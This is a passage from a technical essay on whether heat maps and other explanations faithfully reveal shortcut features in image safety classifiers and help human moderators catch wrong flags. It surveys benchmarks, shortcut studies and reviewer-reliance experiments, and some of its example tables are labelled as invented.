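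Piao and colleagues had Gemini generate the five policies for labelling the pairs. The second most permissive allows sexually suggestive pictures and guns in museum displays, while the strictest bans any picture of a kiss. The benchmark is meant to compare guard models, and most did badly. Over the five policies, LlavaGuard-7B averaged 44.2 out of a possible 100 and QwenGuard-7B averaged 32.8. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7, and a model that Piao and colleagues trained on similarly edited pictures scored 49.4.

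Piao and colleagues didn't test heat maps, so using the pairs for that purpose is a proposal. It could work like this:

1. Choose a guard model and a policy, and record the unsafe score for both pictures in each pair.
2. Compare the two pictures to find the edited region. Discard pairs where the editor changed much of the rest of the picture.
3. Make a heat map for the original picture, and calculate how much of its heat falls inside the edited region.
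4. Check across all pairs whether the maps put more heat there when the edit lowered the score more.

The last step is what separates faithfulness from plausibility. In this invented example, two methods explain the same guard model:

| Edit | Unsafe score before and after | Heat in the edited region, method A | Heat in the edited region, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun becomes camera | 0.92, then 0.08 | 60% | 55% |
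| Knife becomes spoon | 0.90, then 0.87 | 58% | 10% |

Method A highlights the weapon both times and would score higher in any comparison with human markings than Method B, which highlights the weapon only when removing it changes the score. The second pair is more informative, and there should be many like it because guard models often get these pictures wrong.

The edited pictures look natural, which answers much of the objection to deletion tests, but the test can still miss an object the model used. If the knife and something else in the picture were each enough for the flag, replacing the knife would leave the score high. The new object and traces of the editing can also affect the score, so each picture needs a control in which the editor changes something harmless. The benchmark is also small. If 31 pairs were usable and a method passed on 80% of them, the standard error would be about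 7 percentage points, too large to separate methods that perform similarly.

Another check is to compare maps of the same picture under the five policies. If a guard model flags the picture under one policy and passes it under another, but the map stays the same, the map can't explain why the verdicts differ. This check resembles weight randomisation, but it changes the policy instead of the weights.

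The permissive policies also produce wrong flags, which most test sets lack. Under the most permissive policy, every picture in the benchmark counts as safe, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified only 47.5% of them correctly. For each wrongly flagged original, the edited copy shows whether the flag depended on the part the editor changed. But these flags are wrong only under an unusual rule that allows, for instance, images of self-harm. Harmless pictures that real classifiers had flagged, with edited copies of each, would be a more convincing substitute for the cook's photograph.

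## Shortcut features and whether heat maps reveal them

A shortcut feature predicts the label but isn't what the policy is about. One example is the color red, which appears in violent training pictures but also in tomato sauce. The data doesn't distinguish shortcuts from the features a classifier should learn. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut requires someone who knows the subject.

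A guard model can also flag an image wrongly because it misapplies the policy. Suppose an operator allows guns in museum displays, but the model flags one because the policy in its training data banned all guns. The model has detected a relevant object but applied the wrong rule to it. A faithful heat map marks the gun, so a reviewer can see what went wrong, and the operator can try rewriting the policy text. Removing a shortcut, by contrast, usually takes new training pictures that break the link, such as red kitchens labelled safe. The knife in the cook's photograph is an intermediate case, because weapons do matter to a violence policy but most knives are in kitchens.

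### Signs of shortcuts in safety classifiers

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers for sexual images on 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table shows the share that each classifier flagged.

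| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes of women | WikiArt nudes of men | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues count every artwork as safe, although they acknowledge that some artists deliberately blur the line with pornography. Most of these wrong flags look more like a misapplied policy than a shortcut, because the artworks do contain nudity and the classifier doesn't make the exception for art.

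The difference between women and men is a better sign of a shortcut. It is statistically significant for NudeNet and Private Detector, and for NudeNet it appears in all six historical periods studied. But the women and men are in different paintings, so the difference could come from pose or composition. It could also come from the labels, if the labelers counted a woman's bare chest as nudity and a man's as harmless.

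Style seems to matter too. The three classifiers agreed in flagging 81 of the 3,173 WikiArt pictures. These included 11 of the 53 pictures by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. All three became more than 95% accurate on new pictures from those two sources. But they recognised only about 60% of the censored art as safe, and Private Detector fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. Riccio and colleagues conclude that the image alone may not be enough to tell art from pornography. The classifiers may also have learned a new shortcut, telling paintings from photographs, which would have worked well in training because WikiArt is mostly paintings and the Reddit pictures are mostly photographs. This shortcut would fail on the censored art, 67% of which is photographs or photorealistic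 drawings.

A drop in performance on a new kind of picture is another sign of shortcut features. In 2024, Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on real photographs and AI-generated images. For sexual content, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 on real images to 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. For violence, Q16's fell from 0.693 to 0.612. MultiHeaded, the only one trained on generated images, scored higher on generated sexual images (0.815) than on real ones (0.692). The classifiers evidently depend on something about the type of image as well as its content, but the scores don't show what it is.

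### Shortcuts that fill the whole picture

The data that developers use to test guard models can also contain shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues audited five public safety benchmarks in November 2026. Each item pairs a picture with a request to a VLM and is labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers reduced every picture to simple colour statistics on a grid and fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from those numbers alone. They always scored a picture with a classifier fitted on other pictures.

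They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose two unsafe pictures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The picture at 0.9 scores higher than all three safe ones and the picture at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the unsafe picture ranks higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

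The colour statistics scored 0.989 on the VLGuard benchmark and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. They can't recognise a knife or a person, yet they ranked nearly all the unsafe items above the safe ones, perhaps because the safe and unsafe pictures came from different sources. On two other benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, they did little better than chance, at 0.593 and 0.586. But these two had another weakness, because a linear classifier that used only a VLM's visual tokens, with no information about the request, still scored 0.876 to 0.899 on unseen pictures.

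The audit shows that a high score on these benchmarks can't rule out that a guard model relies on colour statistics, but it doesn't show that any particular model does.

A heat map would be little help in finding such a shortcut, because no region can display it. Take a classifier whose score is simply the average brightness of the picture's $n$ pixels:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The gradient is $1/n$ for every pixel, so a plain gradient map is a single flat colour. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel $x_i/n$, which reproduces the picture's brightness. Suppose the cook's photograph has a white plate that covers 10% of the picture with a brightness of 1, and everything else has a brightness of 0.4. The score is 0.46, and the plate receives 0.10 of it, or 22%. Occlusion gives the same values, since blacking out the plate lowers the score by 0.10 and blacking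 out an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.04.

These numbers are all correct, but a developer who saw the plate highlighted on the heat map would probably conclude that the classifier reacts to plates. Film grain, compression and painting style also make heat maps misleading, because their evidence is spread across the whole picture and hiding one part leaves the rest.

#### A test that a single shortcut can't pass

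Removing one shortcut from a benchmark can introduce another. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 pictures with one harmless and one harmful request, so the picture couldn't predict the label. But the wording of the requests could. A linear classifier on the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.965 when the model received a plain grey canvas instead of the picture.

They therefore built a 2×2 control, which crosses two scenes with two requests. Their example is food:

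| | "How do I serve this?" | "Describe this." |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Unsafe | Safe |

A rule that uses only the picture gives both spoiled-food cases the same score, so it can rank the unsafe one first only half the time. A rule that uses only the words has the same problem with the two requests to serve the food. Ordinary AUROC would make this problem harder to see. The picture-only rule ties the unsafe case with one safe case and ranks it above the other two, so its AUROC is $(0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83$, which could pass for a decent result even though the rule ignores the request.

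The real control has 600 such groups, made from MSSBench. Linear classifiers on the internal vectors of two VLMs ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of the groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B, so the vectors contain information about both the scene and the request. Encoding the picture and the request separately and then joining the vectors still gave 93.0% and 85.9%, so most of this accuracy doesn't require the model to combine the two itself.

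The control tests what information the vectors contain, which may differ from the information a guard model uses to reach its verdict. Zhang and colleagues also note that the control can't show whether the model relies on the hazardous object. Testing that would require changing the object and leaving the rest of the scene alone.

### Maps of classifiers with a known shortcut

Testing whether heat maps reveal shortcuts requires classifiers whose shortcuts are already known. Adebayo and colleagues trained such classifiers on hand X-rays sorted by the patient's stage of development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added one artefact to all the training pictures of one class. The artefact was a small text tag like a hospital's label, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

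They then checked whether the network had learned the shortcut. They took artefact-free pictures that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the artefact, and counted how many moved into that class. If more than 85% moved, they called the network a spurious model. A normal model's rate had to stay below 10% for every artefact and every class.

The study tested four gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture. It compared their maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. There were three measures:

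- *Known spurious signal detection* compares the spurious model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the maps of the spurious and normal models on pictures without the tag. A high value is bad, because the spurious model's maps then look normal and give no warning.
- *False alarm* compares the two models' maps on tagged pictures. A high value is bad here too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

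These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The maps mark the tag when the model relies on it, but they also tend to mark it when the model ignores it, as the last column shows. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. This may be because a tag has sharp edges, and the tests with randomised weights showed that some gradient methods trace edges whatever the network has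 learned.

The cause-for-concern scores were between 0.35 and 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. That is weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ on untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut, which is reasonable for a developer who has no normal model to compare theirs with. But the table doesn't show how similar the maps of two normal models would be, so it is unclear how much of the difference the shortcut caused.

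Background blur was much harder to detect. Even when the researchers knew about the blur and compared the maps with an ideal one, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays and at most 0.35 on any task. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the study's appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, without defining the measure. If the result holds, a safety classifier that had learned to associate blurred backgrounds with explicit pictures could produce maps that don't show it.

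#### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge models that classify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and didn't tell the other.

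Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influence function results, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", for which someone has collected example pictures. Influence functions find the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
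|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who didn't know about the shortcut did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the explanations. Only people who had been warned about the shortcut and used TCAV did so, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage in this comparison because someone has to name the suspected concept before TCAV can test it.

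The heat maps were still of some use. People who saw them gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only predictions and had no warning gave both models a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who gave the model that rating might well release it.

The study's advice is to use heat maps to check for a shortcut that one already suspects. The pictures must contain the suspected feature, and the map must explain the class that goes with it. For the red sauce, that means explaining the "violence" score on pictures with a lot of red. Maps of ordinary pictures, or of the "safe" score, could easily miss the shortcut. Maps can also mark a tag that the model does not use, so even a positive result needs another test.

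### Information in the maps that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from an explanation, such as a heat map, whether the model being explained relies on a shortcut. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

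The models had to name the shape in simple computer-drawn pictures from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the entire picture. For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it, starting from different random weights. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

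With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, the scores were well above 0.5:

| Artefact | dSprites | 3dshapes | dSprites, unaffected pictures only | 3dshapes, unaffected pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 1.00 | 0.590 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.996 | 0.689 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.987 | 0.610 | 0.984 |

The unaffected pictures belong to other classes and don't contain the artefact. On 3dshapes, the maps of these pictures had no sign obvious enough for a person to use, yet the classifier was almost always right. It also did well with noise, which fills the whole picture, so a shortcut with no region of its own can evidently still change the pattern of a map. Influential training examples also scored well, between 0.675 and 0.887 over all pictures, while a method that extracts concepts was usually the weakest.

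Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the earlier study. They made an ideal heat map and one of pure noise. On known signal detection, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, whereas on their own measure the scores were 0.823 and 0.512. How poorly structural similarity performs probably depends on how the maps are scaled, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images.

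The reply shows that the maps contain information, but a developer would struggle to use it. The classifier learned from 140 models, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and anyone who could prepare those models would already know which shortcut to suspect. The classifier may also have detected some other effect of training on altered pictures rather than reliance on the artefact, which might explain its success on unaltered pictures. The models only sorted simple shapes, which is very different from what guard models do.

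The two studies are compatible. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see this information, and they suggest finding ways to extract it.

### A white square in an empty corner

Birchfield (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a more encouraging result in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely with AI. One network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 small photographs of each. A second network learned from the same photographs, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every automobile picture.

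The first network was 86.5% accurate without the square and 83.5% with it. The second was 98.0% accurate with the square but only 63.0% without it, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a heat map fell inside the area of the square:

| Network | Test pictures | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
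| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

Neither method produced a false alarm here. The different measures explain the apparent conflict with the tag results. A map can have a bright patch on a tag and resemble the ideal map fairly well, even though its brightest point is somewhere else. Birchfield also knew exactly which 25 pixels to check, so this test used a known shortcut.

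The last row is harder to interpret because the map highlights a corner that contains nothing unusual. The network may be using that corner, since the absence of a square is evidence for "cat", in which case the map is faithful. Or the map may be wrong about this picture and highlight the corner only because training left the network's last layers sensitive to that position, whatever is there. Birchfield counts the result in favour of Grad-CAM, since it exposes the shortcut even when the square is missing, but the numbers alone don't show which explanation is right. Painting a white square into the corner, and separately a patch of another colour, would show how much the score depends on what is there.

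A reviewer who sees a single heat map highlighting an empty corner would probably assume that the tool was broken. After looking at a hundred such maps, a developer would notice that nearly all of them highlight the same corner, and might check the training images to see what appeared there.

### Grouping many maps

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, make this point about heat maps in general. Most methods explain one picture at a time and leave it to a person to notice what keeps recurring, which isn't feasible for thousands of pictures. They propose a method for convolutional classifiers that does part of this work:

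1. For each class, train a small model to predict when the classifier makes mistakes, using the classifier's last feature maps and their gradients.
2. Use the small model to draw a second heat map for each picture, which is meant to mark the features that properly belong to the class.
3. Compare it with the Grad-CAM map, and set the picture aside if the two differ by more than a threshold.
4. Have a person decide whether the difference reveals a shortcut, then retrieve other pictures that strongly activate the same feature.

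Tests on ordinary photographs and AI-generated images revealed a classifier that recognised racquets by the tennis court and trains by the railway tracks. Some of the pictures it retrieved for "train" had no visible train.

The method set aside 35% to 40% of the test pictures. Many of them repeated the same few associations, so a person could judge a large group with one decision. Dammu and Shah didn't measure how many of these associations were real shortcuts. They also warn that if a shortcut has almost no exceptions in the data, the small model may learn it as a proper feature of the class. If every violent picture contained red, the two maps would agree on the red and the method would miss the shortcut.

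A simpler version would suit a platform that keeps records of overturned flags. For each wrongly flagged picture, the developer makes a heat map, cuts out the part of the picture where the map is brightest, and sorts the cut-outs by similarity. Suppose 60 of 100 cut-outs from wrongly flagged kitchen pictures show a red patch. To interpret that figure, the developer needs to make the same cut-outs from kitchen pictures that the classifier passed. If 55 of 100 of those are also red, red is common in kitchens or the heat-map method tends to highlight bright colours. If only 10 of 100 are red, the classifier may well be using red as a shortcut.

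Grouping can work without heat maps. Qu and colleagues clustered misclassified images by their CLIP vectors and looked at a typical image from each cluster. Two patterns stood out among the misclassified generated images. Some showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and others were grids of small pictures. Both patterns involve the whole image, so maps of single regions would have been a poor way to find them.

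### Editing the suspected feature

A group of similar mistakes suggests a cause, which can be tested by changing only the suspected feature and counting how many flags change. Both experiments with known shortcuts relied on edits like this to establish what the networks had learned, before anyone looked at a heat map.

To test their two patterns, Qu and colleagues started with real photographs that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had correctly flagged. They used an image generator to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 pictures. They discarded cases where the new style had altered the content, which left 17 photographs and 153 variations. The share of correct verdicts generally fell as the style became stronger and the grid finer. The sample is small, and the classifiers may have failed just because the pictures were unfamiliar.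 That possibility matters less to someone who has to fix the classifier than knowing that style alone can make it miss a violation.

For the red sauce, a developer could use the 2×2 design to vary the suspected shortcut, the colour red, separately from the violation, violence. The violent pictures should show fights without blood, because blood may itself break the policy. The developer would then use an image editor to change the colour of a shirt in the fight pictures and of the sauce in the kitchen pictures. The table shows invented results for 100 pictures of each kind.

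| | With red | Red changed to blue or white |
|---|---|---|
| Fight without blood | 90 flagged | 55 flagged |
| Cooking | 34 flagged | 3 flagged |

Removing the red clears 31 of the 34 wrong flags, so red was necessary for most of them. It also clears 35 correct flags, which means the classifier depends on red to catch real violence and probably misses fights where nobody wears it. A heat map of the cook's photograph could not show this second problem. If the classifier used red only in kitchens, the top row would barely change.

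Changing a green shirt or a green sauce to blue or white in the same way is a control for traces left by the editing, and it should leave the flags almost unchanged.

Matched pictures could also settle the question that the WikiArt nudes left open. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used sets of pictures that differ only in attributes such as the race or gender of the person shown. They were testing reward models, which score generated images for qualities such as appeal or how well they match a prompt, and they fitted a regression to separate the effects:

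$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score. If gender made no difference, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would be close to zero. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the scores depended on both race and gender. Two of the models, ImageReward and HPS, generally ranked pictures of white people highest. The same calculation would work with a safety classifier's unsafe score. If a picture of a nude woman scored higher than one of a nude man in the same pose, light and setting, composition could not explain the difference.

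Editing an image can test only a shortcut that someone already suspects, and finding one to test takes grouping or a good guess. Edits can also test features that have no outline. A developer can save every picture in a test set with the same compression, add grain, or shift the colour balance with a few lines of code, and then count the flags again.

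## Whether highlighted regions help reviewers catch mistakes

A developer who suspects a shortcut can compare hundreds of heat maps and test the suspicion on edited pictures, but a reviewer usually has one flagged picture and a few seconds to uphold or overturn the flag. The argument for highlighting a region is that a highlight in the wrong place reveals the mistake. If the map of the cook's photograph is brightest on the red sauce, the reviewer should realise the classifier mistook the sauce for blood, and overturn the flag.

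This argument has four premises:

1. The map is faithful, so the highlighted region is what the score depended on.
2. The classifier's mistake appears as a highlight on something irrelevant to the policy.
3. The reviewer notices that the highlight is in the wrong place.
4. When a wrong flag comes with a sensible-looking highlight, the reviewer isn't persuaded to uphold it.

### Testing the premises

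Nobody seems to have measured how faithfully heat maps reflect a guard model's verdicts. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested maps on a general-purpose VLM and found that they did worse on the deletion test when the model's answer was wrong. Maps may therefore be least faithful on wrong flags, where reviewers need them most.

Even when a flag is wrong, a perfectly faithful map may highlight only relevant parts of the image. Suppose a classifier flags a photograph of a child holding a plastic toy gun because it mistakes the toy for a real weapon. The score depends on the gun, so a faithful map highlights the gun, and a person looking for the supposed weapon would point to the same place. The orange tip of the barrel would reveal the mistake, but a map of the evidence for "weapon" probably won't single it out. The same problem arises when a policy is misapplied, as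 with the gun in a museum display.

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) gives some idea of how common such errors are in a classifier of everyday objects. Shen and Huang looked at 200 randomly chosen mistakes and sorted them into five types. In 112, the classifier confused things that look alike. In 44, it seemed to have used only part of the object, and in 20 it had named a different object in the picture. Only 18 seemed to come from the background, such as the label "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. The other 6 pictures had wrong labels in the dataset. A highlight would fall outside the labelled object in the 18 background cases and the 20 with a different object, or 19% of the mistakes. The share could be very different for a safety classifier, but a platform could find out by sorting a few hundred of its own overturned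 flags.

#### Whether people notice

Shen and Huang then tested whether heat maps help people understand such mistakes. They showed crowd workers each misclassified picture with its correct label and asked which of five labels the classifier had given it. One group also saw five heat maps of the picture, made with three methods that included Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. This group guessed correctly less often, 63% of the time compared with 73% for the group without maps. In an earlier, less strictly controlled experiment, the figures were 73% with maps and 81% without.

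| Type of mistake | Pictures | Right guesses with heat maps | Right guesses without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Only part of the object used | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Different object named | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Background | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The drops for lookalikes and for backgrounds were statistically significant. The toy gun is a lookalike, so the drop for lookalikes is unsurprising. The drop for backgrounds is more concerning, because a heat map should expose that kind of mistake.

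A reviewer already knows the classifier's label and has to decide whether it is right, while the workers in this experiment had to choose from five labels. The four wrong labels were random, so workers without maps could do well by choosing the one that best matched the picture, and the maps may have distracted the other workers from doing this. Seeing five maps at once may also have been confusing, and a single box might work better. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that people understand a heat map just by looking at it.

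#### Whether people are persuaded

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the reviewer's decision by showing people one prediction at a time with its explanation and asking whether the prediction was correct. One test used pictures of birds, with the species names hidden so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. With Grad-CAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On photographs of everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Three other kinds of explanation did little better, with people believing between 54% and 64% of the wrong predictions.

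In a second task, participants saw four possible answers for each picture, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right and 26.4% when it had been wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, because participants would have had nothing to judge without species names or maps. Some of the participants' belief in wrong predictions may therefore reflect a general tendency to say yes. Participants also had to rely on the maps alone, while a reviewer can see the tomatoes on the cook's chopping board. The experiment suggests that a map alone does little to help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, so reviewers have to use the rest of the picture to do so.

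How accurately a map located the object had almost no effect on whether people believed the prediction, so a developer can't use a map's overlap with human markings to predict how much it will help a reviewer.

A recent study of reviewers at work also suggests that they accept too many of an AI's findings. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video ads with an AI judge's findings on the screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about errors in how the product looked. But the judge's precision was only 0.46 against labels from people who couldn't see its findings, so about 46 of every 100 findings were right and 54 were wrong. Even if the reviewers accepted all 46, they must also have accepted 29 of the wrong ones, more than half. However, the judge may have found some real errors that the people labelling without its help missed, in which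 case fewer of its findings were wrong. The task was also quality control, where accepting a false finding does less harm than wrongly removing someone's photograph.

### Counting the right mistakes

Whether highlights help depends on what you measure. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 flags, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. The table shows invented results with and without highlights.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
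|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned, out of 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Right flags overturned, out of 900 | 90 | 36 |
| Correct decisions overall | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Time per image | 18 seconds | 15 seconds |

With highlights, the reviewers are faster and more accurate, but they catch 15 fewer wrong flags. The highlights make them more willing to uphold any flag, and average accuracy rises because correct flags are nine times as common as wrong ones. A reviewer who upheld every flag without looking would be right 90% of the time, more often than the careful reviewers in the first column.

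The change also means that 54 fewer harmful pictures go back online. A platform might accept 15 more wrongly blocked pictures in exchange, at least for the most serious categories. But it can only make that choice knowingly if it counts the two kinds of mistake separately.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For a reviewer, that means upholding a wrong flag or overturning a correct one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter measure, which counts over-reliance only when a person first decides correctly and then switches to follow incorrect advice. Applying this measure to highlights would require recording the reviewer's decision before and after the highlight appears, which would separate the mistakes caused by the highlight from those the reviewer would have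 made anyway.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that AI help improved people's accuracy mostly when the AI was right. They asked people the questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident, and showed some participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This help raised average accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly.

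The model was right on 37.7% of these questions, and those questions accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. In a queue where 90% of the flags are right, the same two effects would average to a gain of about 16 points, nearly all of it on flags that needed no correction.

The help didn't make people perform worse when the model was wrong, so this result is milder than the invented one in the table. But the researchers also found that on tedious tasks, which are common in moderation, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. The participants were members of the public, and the questions were about knowledge, long texts and detecting deception, not pictures.

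In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people an AI's prediction made them more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. The paper recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

Review time should also be measured separately for obvious and doubtful flags. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, had 1,854 people choose which of two posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because they had to weigh other details. Saving three seconds on obvious flags gives reviewers more time for the others, but if highlights save that time on doubtful flags, they may have cut short the thinking that would have caught a mistake.

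#### Harmful pictures that never reach the queue

None of these measures covers harmful pictures that the classifier passed. Highlights can't reveal these, because reviewers see only flagged pictures. In *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026), a model marks the part of a short video that a reviewer should check. It found only 60.1% of the violations that don't appear as text, and many of those it missed were QR codes that appeared for less than a second. A reviewer who watched only the marked clips wouldn't see the violations it missed.

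The remedy is to check a random sample of what the classifier let through. *RAVEN* (2025) describes an advertising system in which staff review randomly chosen ads that are already online, partly to discover new kinds of violation. Random checks take a lot of work when violations are rare. If one in every 500 images the classifier let through is harmful, reviewers have to look at 5,000 to find about ten.

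### Professional moderators and marked text

The best evidence from professional moderators is about text. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings: the post alone, the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke, and the post with the relevant words marked and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

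Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Marked words saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which is about 22 minutes out of five hours for 1,000 flagged posts. The policy rule made no difference. With marked words, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three had started with marked words, so they may have been slower partly because they were still getting used to the posts.

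In each setting, 10% of the posts were wrongly flagged and broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on either kind of post. Each moderator saw about 80 harmless posts per setting, which makes roughly 2,000 decisions across the group. If those decisions were independent, a change of more than about three percentage points would probably have been significant. The wrong markings evidently did little to persuade the moderators, which is a much better result than Kim and colleagues found with the public.

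One reason may be that professional moderators know the policy well. Another may be that they could read the whole post in a few seconds, so they didn't have to rely on the marked words. The result is less certain because crowd workers supplied the answers counted as correct, and some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may have been better judgements than the crowd workers' answers.

Most of the markings came from people who had annotated the posts by hand, and none came from a classifier, because the best available model scored only 53% on a measure of how well it reproduced such annotations. In the terms used for images, the moderators saw the violation region. The experiment shows that accurate markings of the violation can save professionals some time, but not what effect a map of the decision region would have, since that map might mark something the policy doesn't mention.

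Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the marked words. People seem to like explanations whether or not they help. On average, participants in *HIVE* would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. Reviewers may therefore tell a platform that heat maps are useful even if the maps don't help them catch wrong flags.

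Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tested markings that did come from a classifier. They asked 283 people to check 12 tweets that a model had flagged as hateful, half of them wrongly. Some participants also saw which words mattered most to the model, according to LIME. The main results include only significant differences, and they don't list a gain in accuracy over seeing no explanation. The model had been least confident about these tweets, so they were probably hard for people too.

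### The missing trial with image moderators

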